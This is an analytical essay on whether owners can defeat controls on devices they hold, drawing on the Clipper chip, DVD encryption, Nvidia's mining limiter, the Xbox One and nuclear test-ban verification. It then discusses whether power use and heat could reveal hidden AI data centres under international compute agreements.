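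The NSA had given Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, samples of a related device and permission to publish what he found. In 1994 he showed that a user could use the Clipper chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from reading the messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994), which issued the Clipper standard, replied on 2 June that the scheme still met its basic design objective.

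Blaze's result supports the claim that owners can defeat controls on devices they hold. He could experiment as often as he liked on hardware attached to his own computer, and the secrecy of the design did not stop him from finding a flaw. But he writes that although his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, key escrow would probably have failed even with a sturdier mechanism.

His main reason is economic. By then programmers could add encryption to software at almost no cost per copy, and Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy, a strong email encryption program, for free in 1991, but Clipper required a special chip. AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around it, and the government had agreed to buy a significant quantity to secure the company's cooperation. The boxes sold for more than $1,000 each. Criminals had no reason to choose encryption that the police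 had announced they could read, and honest customers had little reason to pay extra for it.

Honest customers also had grounds for distrust, however well engineers built the chip. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, argued that any such scheme is inherently risky because somebody has to store the keys, and a thief can get at them by technical means, by exploiting mistakes or by bribing staff. They expected very substantial costs and risks at the scale the police wanted. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, applied the argument to newer systems, many of which delete the key to each conversation so that a later theft reveals nothing. A government that wants to read old messages has to make companies keep keys they should delete for security. This danger falls on users who obey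 the rule, and it would remain even if no owner ever defeated a chip.

Clipper therefore clearly shows users choosing something else, but it is a weak test of whether they could have defeated the hardware. Hardly anyone owned a Clipper device, so there was little motive to attack one. A compulsory scheme with no legal alternative would have been a better test, but the US government never imposed one. Clipper is also a weak precedent for NVIDIA to cite against chip tracking, because buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives than telephone users had.

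The government tried several revised schemes under the name "key recovery", then gave up and relaxed its export rules around the end of the decade. The police did better without Clipper than they had feared. Of 3,194 wiretaps reported for 2010, investigators met encryption in six, and in none of the six did it stop them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that a message protected in transit usually exists unprotected on some general-purpose computer at one end, where investigators can get at it. (These figures come from before the spread of messaging apps that encrypt by default.)

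### Copy protection and the darknet

The best-known argument that copy protection must fail came from inside the industry that was building it. Four Microsoft employees, speaking for themselves, published it in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital works, including friends who swap discs. They started from three assumptions:

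1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy works if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

If these assumptions hold, a protection system can only delay the first unprotected copy. After that, the work spreads from user to user, however strong the original protection was. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" concluded that the darknet would persist and that sellers would have to compete with it on convenience and price.

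Much depends on the words "widely distributed", by which they meant sales to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Suppose one buyer in a million is able and willing to break a lock and share the result, and that buyers act independently. The chance that at least one of N buyers does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

If each buyer has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating a control, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995 percent with ten million buyers and about 0.1 percent with a thousand. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a valuable target would attract more effort, but the calculation shows why military and industrial secrets were left out of the argument.

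DVD encryption is a good example. From 1996, film studios protected their discs with an encryption system called CSS, whose secrets had to be present in every player. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people who stayed anonymous released DeCSS, a program that removed the protection. Copies spread through websites and newsgroups, and people printed the code on T-shirts, although a 1998 American law had made it a crime to distribute such tools. Biddle and colleagues describe CSS as weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks, in which what an attacker learns from one player works on all the others.

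Designers can limit the damage from a leaked secret by giving different customers different secrets. A satellite television company broadcasts one encrypted signal to perhaps millions of homes, which all need the same key, so one leak can cost the company revenue from every home. A cable company can more cheaply send different signals to small groups, so it loses less from each leak. Separate keys only partly protect films, because a customer who breaks one player can still share the film itself.

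Copyright owners found weak points in the darknet. Legal threats closed the first large music servers soon after they appeared in the late 1990s. Napster, which began in 1999, left songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, which courts ordered it to police. Its successor Gnutella had no central operator to sue, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify them. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" predicted that if lawsuits destroyed every global network, people would go back to sharing among friends, helped by cheap discs and large hard drives. Because groups of friends overlap, popular works would still reach almost everyone, though obscure works might not. The paper accepted that even weak protection is highly effective where groups are isolated from one another.

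"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" also noted that a business can survive after its copy protection is broken. It said protected DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. In 2002 a film took a long time to download and cost a few dollars to rent, so most people rented it. For music, the paper predicted that sellers would probably earn more without protection, since a protected song is worth less to a paying customer than the free copy. Apple, then the largest online music seller, began selling its whole music catalogue without copy protection in 2009.

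Biddle and colleagues compared two ways of marking films, which helps to separate possession from restriction. A film company can put a hidden watermark in its films and have every player contain a detector that blocks unlicensed copies. Or it can put a different fingerprint in each copy it sells and, if a copy turns up on the darknet, look up who bought it. Biddle and colleagues thought watermark detectors were doomed, because typically all the detectors would share one secret key, which would leak, and the owners of millions of players would not replace them. Anyone with a detector could also use it to check whether they had removed the mark.

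They found fewer technical faults in fingerprinting, though they did not know whether fingerprints would deter anyone or persuade a court. The seller keeps the only detector, so a buyer who tries to erase the fingerprint cannot be sure it is gone, although several buyers who pool their copies can still damage it. Fingerprinting also differs from watermark detection in that it only detects and does not restrict, but the advantages the paper lists for it come from keeping the key and the detector out of the buyer's hands.

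### Nvidia's limit on mining

In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum on its GeForce graphics cards, which use a general-purpose chip it had already designed to draw the images in computer games. The cards were also good at mining, and miners were buying so many that gamers could not find any. Mining then meant racing to guess the solutions to numerical puzzles for a reward. A card's hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second, largely determined what a miner earned.

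On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would look for particular attributes of Ethereum's algorithm. Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of processors without display outputs. The underlying difficulty, which Nvidia acknowledged in the announcement, is that its graphics chips are programmable and users constantly find new applications for them.

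Nvidia was confident in the limiter. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that a company representative described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore full speed.

Nvidia itself caused the first serious breach, within three weeks of the card's release on 25 February, by publishing a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. Withdrawing the driver did not help, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, because the cards accepted any driver with Nvidia's digital signature, and this one was genuine and had no expiry date. Anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it and pass it on. At the time, an RTX 3060 running at full speed earned a miner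 about $5 a day. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, large mining companies preferred Linux, and some of the other checks still worked.

Nvidia then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", as Wuebbling announced in May 2021 in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards already sold kept their full speed, and AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, put no such limit on its products. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, defended the restricted cards as the most effective way to ease the shortage for gamers, ForkLog reported in *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*.

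Miners gradually recovered the speed they had lost. *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one mining program got restricted cards up to 70 percent of full speed, and another used the remaining 30 percent to mine a second currency at the same time. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a complete unlock for some cards, as The Block reported in *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti and saw the hash rate rise from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. Only two newer models stayed restricted, and Tom's Hardware soon reported in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* that NiceHash had got those to 90 percent of full speed.

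Ethereum abandoned mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the mining limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change with a test on a related currency and called the limiter practically pointless.

Nvidia's mining limiter had some effect before owners defeated it. Ethereum mining ended 567 days after the release of the RTX 3060, and NiceHash's complete unlock arrived on day 436. For roughly three-quarters of that period, most miners with restricted cards mined Ethereum at less than full speed. A miner who earns half as much needs at least twice as long to recover the price of a card, so even a limit that can be partly bypassed makes the card a worse investment. It is unclear whether gamers got more cards as a result, because graphics card prices fell in 2022 along with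 mining profits.

All four mechanisms were at work. Nvidia could recognise Ethereum's algorithm but not mining in general, so other currencies ran at full speed. NiceHash had cards to study and more than a year to study them, and its method was software that anyone could download. Miners could also buy older Nvidia cards or AMD's. The breach in March 2021, however, had little to do with owners. Whoever holds the signing key can remove a restriction by accident, and the maker cannot undo the mistake if the devices accept an old signature for ever.

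### What Rice's theorem rules out

Nvidia's trouble recognising mining has a theoretical counterpart in Rice's theorem, a 1951 result on the limits of programs that inspect other programs.

Suppose an inspector program could always determine correctly whether any other program would ever copy a film. For any program P that has nothing to do with films, someone could write a program Q that runs P and then copies a film. Q copies a film only if P finishes, so the inspector's answer about Q would also show whether P ever finishes.

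But Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can answer that question for every P. If an inspector could, a programmer could use it to write a program that checks whether it will itself finish, then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong, so the inspector cannot exist. The same construction works for behaviour other than copying films.

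The theorem resembles Doctorow's claim in his 2011 talk that nobody knows how to make a computer useless only to wrongdoers, though he does not mention the theorem there. He expects other industries to ask for such a computer with better reasons than the film studios had, and he admits that some future programs will alarm even him.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem as an argument against restrictions. A maker that can live with refusing some harmless programs can still build an inspector that never passes a forbidden one. (Strictly speaking, the theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could check them all. For one gigabyte n is about 8 billion, and nobody could.)

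Rice's theorem also covers what a program computes but not how much work it does. It is easy to decide whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for that many steps. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a cap on total computation, which matters for AI rules that use a compute threshold. But counting steps cannot distinguish training from another calculation of the same size.

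With an approved list, the maker needs no inspector. It digitally signs each program it accepts, and the machine checks the signature before running anything. That check always finishes and does not require the machine to understand the program. People at the company decide what to sign, and they can reject anything they find doubtful. Doctorow's claim still holds, because it concerns computers that run everything except a few forbidden programs. This machine runs only a few permitted programs, so its owner gives up most of the benefit of a general-purpose computer. The maker also has to be careful about approved programs that run other programs, such as web browsers.

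### How long the Xbox One lasted

Owners may be able to remove the check that enforces an approved list, and for a long time owners of game consoles could. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, conceded that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, although makers since the first Atari had more or less designed them to prevent it. Chen was a security engineer on Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013 and ran only games that Microsoft had signed. When he spoke, it had gone nearly six years without being modified to play pirated games.

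The Xbox One's lock held for about 12 years after the console's release. Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented the first hack in March 2026, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). Microsoft cannot repair the flaw in existing consoles, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) notes that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use. Microsoft released the console's successor in November 2020, so the lock outlasted the period when it protected most of the company's sales.

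Microsoft's console is the strongest evidence against the claim that owners always defeat controls on devices they hold. The company's engineers assumed from the start that the attacker would own the machine. Millions of people had the console at home, and many attempts to defeat its controls failed. An attack finally worked, but it does not spread as a simple download.

The Xbox lock may have lasted partly because people had little reason to break it. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the lock, and many Xbox games were also sold for ordinary computers, where they were easier to pirate. A lock is less useful when users can switch to another product, but it may also last longer.

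Phones also use approved lists. Over the years, hobbyists removed the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications from many models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, therefore overstates the case when it cites the iPhone as a product whose hardware ensures that nobody can install such applications (CNAS 2024). Apple kept closing the gaps the hobbyists had used, which it could do because its phones regularly receive new software. A maker that can update its devices can respond to an attack, and so regains some of the advantage of time.

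The four controls lasted for very different periods:

| Control | In use from | Public breaks | When it lost its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | 1993 | 1994, by Blaze | By 1996, for lack of buyers |
| DVD encryption | 1996 | 1999, by Johansen and two others | Still in use on discs |
| Nvidia's mining limit | February 2021 | March 2021, by Nvidia's own error; May 2022, by NiceHash | September 2022, when Ethereum mining ended |
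| Xbox One's approved list | November 2013 | March 2026, by Gaasedelen | Gradually, after the new console of November 2020 |

Owners had physical possession in all four cases, so possession cannot by itself explain why one lock lasted three years and another twelve. The ease of copying the attack explains the difference better. DeCSS and NiceHash's software each needed only a download, whereas Gaasedelen's attack is hard to repeat on a large scale. Ease of copying matters less when one owner has many devices, because a company with 10,000 identical chips could spread the cost of a difficult attack over all of them without sharing the method.

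The known attackers also lacked the budget of a government or a large technology company. They were a researcher with sample hardware, a teenager and two friends, a mining software company, and a security specialist. The Xbox One's record shows that a careful manufacturer can keep hobbyists and pirates out for twelve years, but it is poor evidence of how long the same design would withstand a state laboratory.

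## The case that consent, numbers and tolerance explain the contrast

A government that joins a test ban agrees to limits on its own testing and, as the Office of Technology Assessment described the bargain, sees its rival limited in return. Microsoft did not ask buyers of the Xbox One whether they wanted its lock, and someone who buys a film gains nothing when other buyers refrain from copying it.

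Besides consent, the political explanation relies on the small number of governments that could break a test ban and on their tolerance of a little cheating.

Consent may help explain why so few governments have tested nuclear weapons since the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced tests since then, and none of them has signed the treaty. This does not prove that signing restrained anyone, because a government that plans to test has a good reason not to sign. Consent also does not explain why seismometers detected the tests of a government that never consented.

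### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula that gives the odds of one leak among many buyers also works for detection. Suppose a government carries out five secret tests, and monitors have an independent 30 percent chance of detecting each one. They catch at least one with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The monitors need to catch a cheating government only once, but a lock fails if even one user breaks it. If each of a million users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it, at least one almost certainly will.

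This reasoning mattered in the dispute over Soviet yields. In early 1987 the Defense Department told two Senate committees that seismic estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower. The chance of two such explosions both being measured that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. The error could just as easily make a 300-kiloton test look like 450.

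All these figures assume that the errors are independent. If analysts had misjudged the rock under the Soviet test site, every reading would have been wrong in the same direction, and a government that knew this could have exploited it repeatedly. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment put great weight on calibrating test sites. The 83 percent figure has the same weakness. A cavity that hides one test would probably hide the next four, so the chance of detecting at least one of the five might be much closer to 30 percent.

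A lock is more likely to withstand many attempts to break it when those attempts are not independent. Millions of people owned the same console, and for twelve years the design that stopped one owner from breaking its protections also stopped nearly all the others.

Repetition also produces false alarms. If the Soviet Union had set off 20 explosions at exactly the legal limit, there would have been a 92 percent chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more. Because nobody can predict a weapon's yield exactly, the American and Soviet governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. Anyone monitoring a million people cannot resolve false alarms through talks like these. If they wrongly flag one honest user in a thousand, they accuse a thousand innocent people.

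Small numbers are less reassuring in other ways. Five governments with weapons laboratories may be more likely to defeat a device than a million film fans are. Repetition also doesn't help the monitors if the cheater needs only one attempt.

### How much cheating a treaty can absorb

The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that governments might reasonably choose even a complete test ban without perfect monitoring, if minor undetected cheating would matter little and the political advantages outweighed the risk. It compared a treaty to a rule that each party must stay on its own side of a frozen river. Thin ice represents a high chance of detection, and deep water represents serious consequences. If the water is deep and there is nothing worth taking on the far bank, even fairly thick ice will deter people from crossing.

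People who agree about what seismology can detect can still disagree about the nuclear test-ban treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes monitoring, a technical capability, from verification, a judgement that the capability is enough for security. Supporters of the treaty argue that any test small enough to escape notice would be too small to affect the strategic balance. Opponents believe that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

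Officials can also change the standard for verification for reasons that have little to do with instruments. In 1974 American officials considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough to verify the 150-kiloton limit. By the late 1980s they were asking for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for the cable method they wanted to use at Soviet test sites. Many people suspected they had chosen the standard to suit the method. Seismologists had become better at estimating yields since 1974, yet officials now found seismic estimates inadequate. This is good evidence that politics decides what counts as successful verification.

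Copy protection can usually tolerate fewer failures than explosion monitoring can. A small undetected explosion gives one government some data, while a leaked film is soon available to everyone who wants it, as the darknet argument predicts. But how much failure a rule can tolerate depends on its purpose. Film studios wanted DVD encryption to protect revenue, and judged by sales, the leaks did not make it a failure.

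The Clipper chip failed for lack of consent, since few people chose to buy it. Tolerance again does not explain the failure. A suspect who avoided the chip would have hidden only their own calls, so the police could have put up with some evasion.

### What happens after detection

North Korea tested nuclear weapons five more times after seismologists detected its first explosion. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions, but these did not stop the programme. Fred Iklé, a RAND strategist who later ran the American arms control agency, had warned about this problem before any test ban existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains.

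Iklé developed the point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article that *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) summarises and updates. He separated restorative measures, which put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent, because a cheater who faced nothing else could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

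A little algebra shows why. Suppose undetected cheating is worth G to the violator. Detection has probability q, cancels the gain and adds a penalty C. Cheating then pays on average if

(1 − q)G > qC.

If the response to cheating only restores the earlier situation, the penalty C is zero, and a cheater can expect to gain unless detection is certain. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. With an 83 percent chance, it has to be only about a fifth of the gain. Good sensors therefore reduce the penalty a treaty needs, but they don't remove the need for someone to impose it.

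Iklé doubted that governments would respond to treaty violations. He wrote that the injured countries must be ready for a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Roberts adds that treaties with many members are harder to enforce, since a violation may threaten only some members. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

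Evidence from one government's intelligence services may not persuade other governments. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts thinks such failures damaged American credibility, but he also notes that arguing about evidence is more convenient than acting on it. The American charge that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020 faces the same obstacle, because much of the supporting evidence is unpublished.

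Part of the contrast between test bans and copy protection comes from judging them by different standards. People call test-ban monitoring a success because it finds explosions and copy protection a failure because it does not prevent copying. If finding violators were enough, the lawyers who could identify Gnutella's main suppliers would count as successful too.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

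If inspectors could go anywhere, most cheating would be hard to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely make a deal that allows this, when both would save the cost of an arms race. They answer that monitoring also exposes information that would help an enemy in war.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. A secret effort succeeds in a given period with probability λ, in which case everybody learns of the new weapon. If the effort has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the state keeps the deal if

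[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the value of the deal that a cheater would forfeit, G is the gain from acquiring the weapon rather than being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a one-third chance of detecting the effort. If G doubles, they need an 89 percent chance.

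This condition sets a minimum for monitoring. Monitoring also has a maximum, because the monitoring state may learn so much about the other's defences that it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

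The trade-off fits the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could check compliance without inspectors. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and inspectors would have had to look closely to notice. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

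Engineers can sometimes reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. American negotiators also devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that could show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

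Iraq in the 1990s is a more troubling case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the two sides could have avoided the 2003 war. Their conclusion assumes that weapons were the main reason for the invasion. The case bears on AI either way, because Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and in Iraq that presumption was wrong.

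In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting other information worst. They classify 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Verifiers need close inspections when the two uses look alike, and those inspections expose a great deal of other information when the technology is widely used.

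| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The pattern is suggestive, but they sorted the technologies into the categories themselves, and governments may fail to agree because they do not want an agreement. The nuclear case is the most informative. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors who see the whole plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Most governments have therefore accepted inspectors from the International Atomic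 Energy Agency (IAEA).

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. They recommend rules about behaviour, whose effects others can observe, and accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their prediction is less convincing for a ceiling on training compute. The ceiling applies whatever the model is for, so a verifier has to measure only the size of a training run. The secrecy problem remains, because an inspector in a data centre might see valuable models and code. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that analyse this material confidentially, much as the missile sensor did.

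### Physical programmes that escaped notice

Governments detected explosions but missed at least two other large physical programmes, which they should have found just as readily if physics alone made detection easy.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq hid how far its nuclear programme had gone. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. At other sites, its engineers were building machines that used large magnets to separate the uranium isotope needed for bombs. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. The machines needed a lot of electricity, but Iraq supplied the main plant, at Tarmiya, through buried cables. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the war. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme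 for several more years, and according to Coe and Vaynman, the remaining secrets came out because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was larger and lasted longer. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its work under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

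The Soviet case also weakens the political explanation. The Soviet government had consented to the Biological Weapons Convention, and only a few of its members were especially important. But the treaty had no system of inspections, and governments had no good way to find out who was breaking it. A large Soviet violation went on for nearly two decades. Vaynman and Volpe trace the difficulty to the technology, since the agents are microscopic and much of the work has peaceful uses.

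### What a useful signature needs

Both programmes were physical, and Iraq's used a lot of power, but neither had a signature like an explosion's. Three properties of a signature seem to matter. It must be distinctive enough for an observer to rule out innocent causes. It must reach sensors that the verifier controls. And the violator must be unable to shrink it below the detection threshold without giving up most of what it wanted from the violation.

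| Activity | Distinctive | Reaches the verifier's sensors | Stays large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground test of several kilotons | Yes | Yes, through rock | Yes, even with muffling |
| Building a battleship | Yes | Yes, through spies and newspapers | Yes |
| Iraq's magnetic enrichment | No, it resembled other industry | Partly | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Hardly, apart from the accident | No |
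| Copying a film at home | No | No | No |

The Iraqi and Soviet cases don't refute a physical explanation limited to activities with all three properties. The explanation would be circular, though, if people decided that a signature was useful only after somebody had caught a violator. They have to measure the signature in advance, against innocent activity and against an opponent trying to hide it. In 1959 many experts would have called small underground explosions not distinctive, and they would have been right given the methods of the time.

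### How distant sensors make consent easier

Defenders of the physical explanation can reply that governments accepted test bans partly because physics limited what monitoring would reveal. A seismometer abroad records explosions and earthquakes but cannot show where a country keeps its missiles or how well it guards its leaders. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better seismology increases the chance of detection without giving away other secrets.

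The order of events supports this. The 1963 treaty banned only the kinds of test that governments could monitor from outside. Similarly, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a comparable agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not tell military missiles from space rockets. Telling them apart became easier once the missiles moved into hardened silos. On either account, outside monitoring had improved before the 1972 agreement.

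Sensors cannot make rivals want a deal, however. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that states must be willing to negotiate before technical questions matter, and finds that this willingness is missing. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that the opposed objectives of the United States, China and Russia make meaningful arms control impossible. That is probably too strong, because the two states in Coe and Vaynman's model want opposite things throughout and can still gain from an agreement, since arming is expensive.

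Politics also affects physical detection. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that treaties improve monitoring because they can require governments to exchange data and calibrate their test sites. Governments can later withdraw that help. Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States lost the inspections and data exchanges that depended on Russian cooperation but kept its satellites and seismometers.

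## Can energy use and heat reveal hidden AI computing?

Like an underground explosion, a large data centre releases energy that reaches sensors its operator cannot tamper with. A verifier must also distinguish that energy from that of innocent activity, and the energy must stay large for as long as the computing is worth forbidding. Data centres meet these two conditions much less well than explosions do.

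### Why computing gives off heat

A chip computes by switching billions of tiny circuits on and off, and every switch turns a little electricity into heat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's power,

P = αCV²f + P₀.

Here C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the number of cycles per second. P₀ is the power the chip draws whether or not it is computing.

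Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, which the operator has to remove. More computing on the same kind of chip therefore needs a bigger power supply and cooling system. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip.

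### What outsiders can observe

In a satellite image, a data centre looks much like a warehouse apart from its cooling equipment, which must sit outdoors or on the roof to release heat. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines such images with building permits and company documents to estimate the power and computing capacity of large sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the institute warns that its estimates from cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, and that it may never hear of some sites below 100 megawatts. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using the chips inside.

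An ordinary photograph also cannot show whether the machines are running, but an infrared image can. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images reveal when a site's chillers and substations start up. DataCentreNews UK reports that the images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night. Outsiders can also use satellites to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes sites in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis, Tennessee, where satellite images contradicted company announcements.

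Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across, but a government can refuse to let them into its airspace. A power company's records can reveal a heavy load that barely changes between day and night, unlike that of an office or a shop. A verifier needs the company's cooperation to see those records.

Sensors in the ground can pick up the vibration of cooling compressors, even from an underground site, but only from nearby. They can help confirm a suspicion about one building, but they cannot be used to search a whole country the way seismometers are used to search for explosions.

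### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* examined how these signs weaken as a facility gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones.

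Three percent is still a lot of buildings, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings and most are small. Analysts would also have to look at the towers' size, since many small buildings with a cooling tower have only a modest rooftop unit.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size from above. On the grid, 335 to 1,325 data centres, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
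| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings, and millions of electricity customers |

The data-centre counts are worldwide estimates, and the count for the largest class is probably too low because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. So although a power company can easily see a 10-megawatt load, it is hard to tell from other industry, as Iraq's enrichment plant was.

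Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is hiding them. At 1,000, the signs are hard to distinguish from those of other buildings, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

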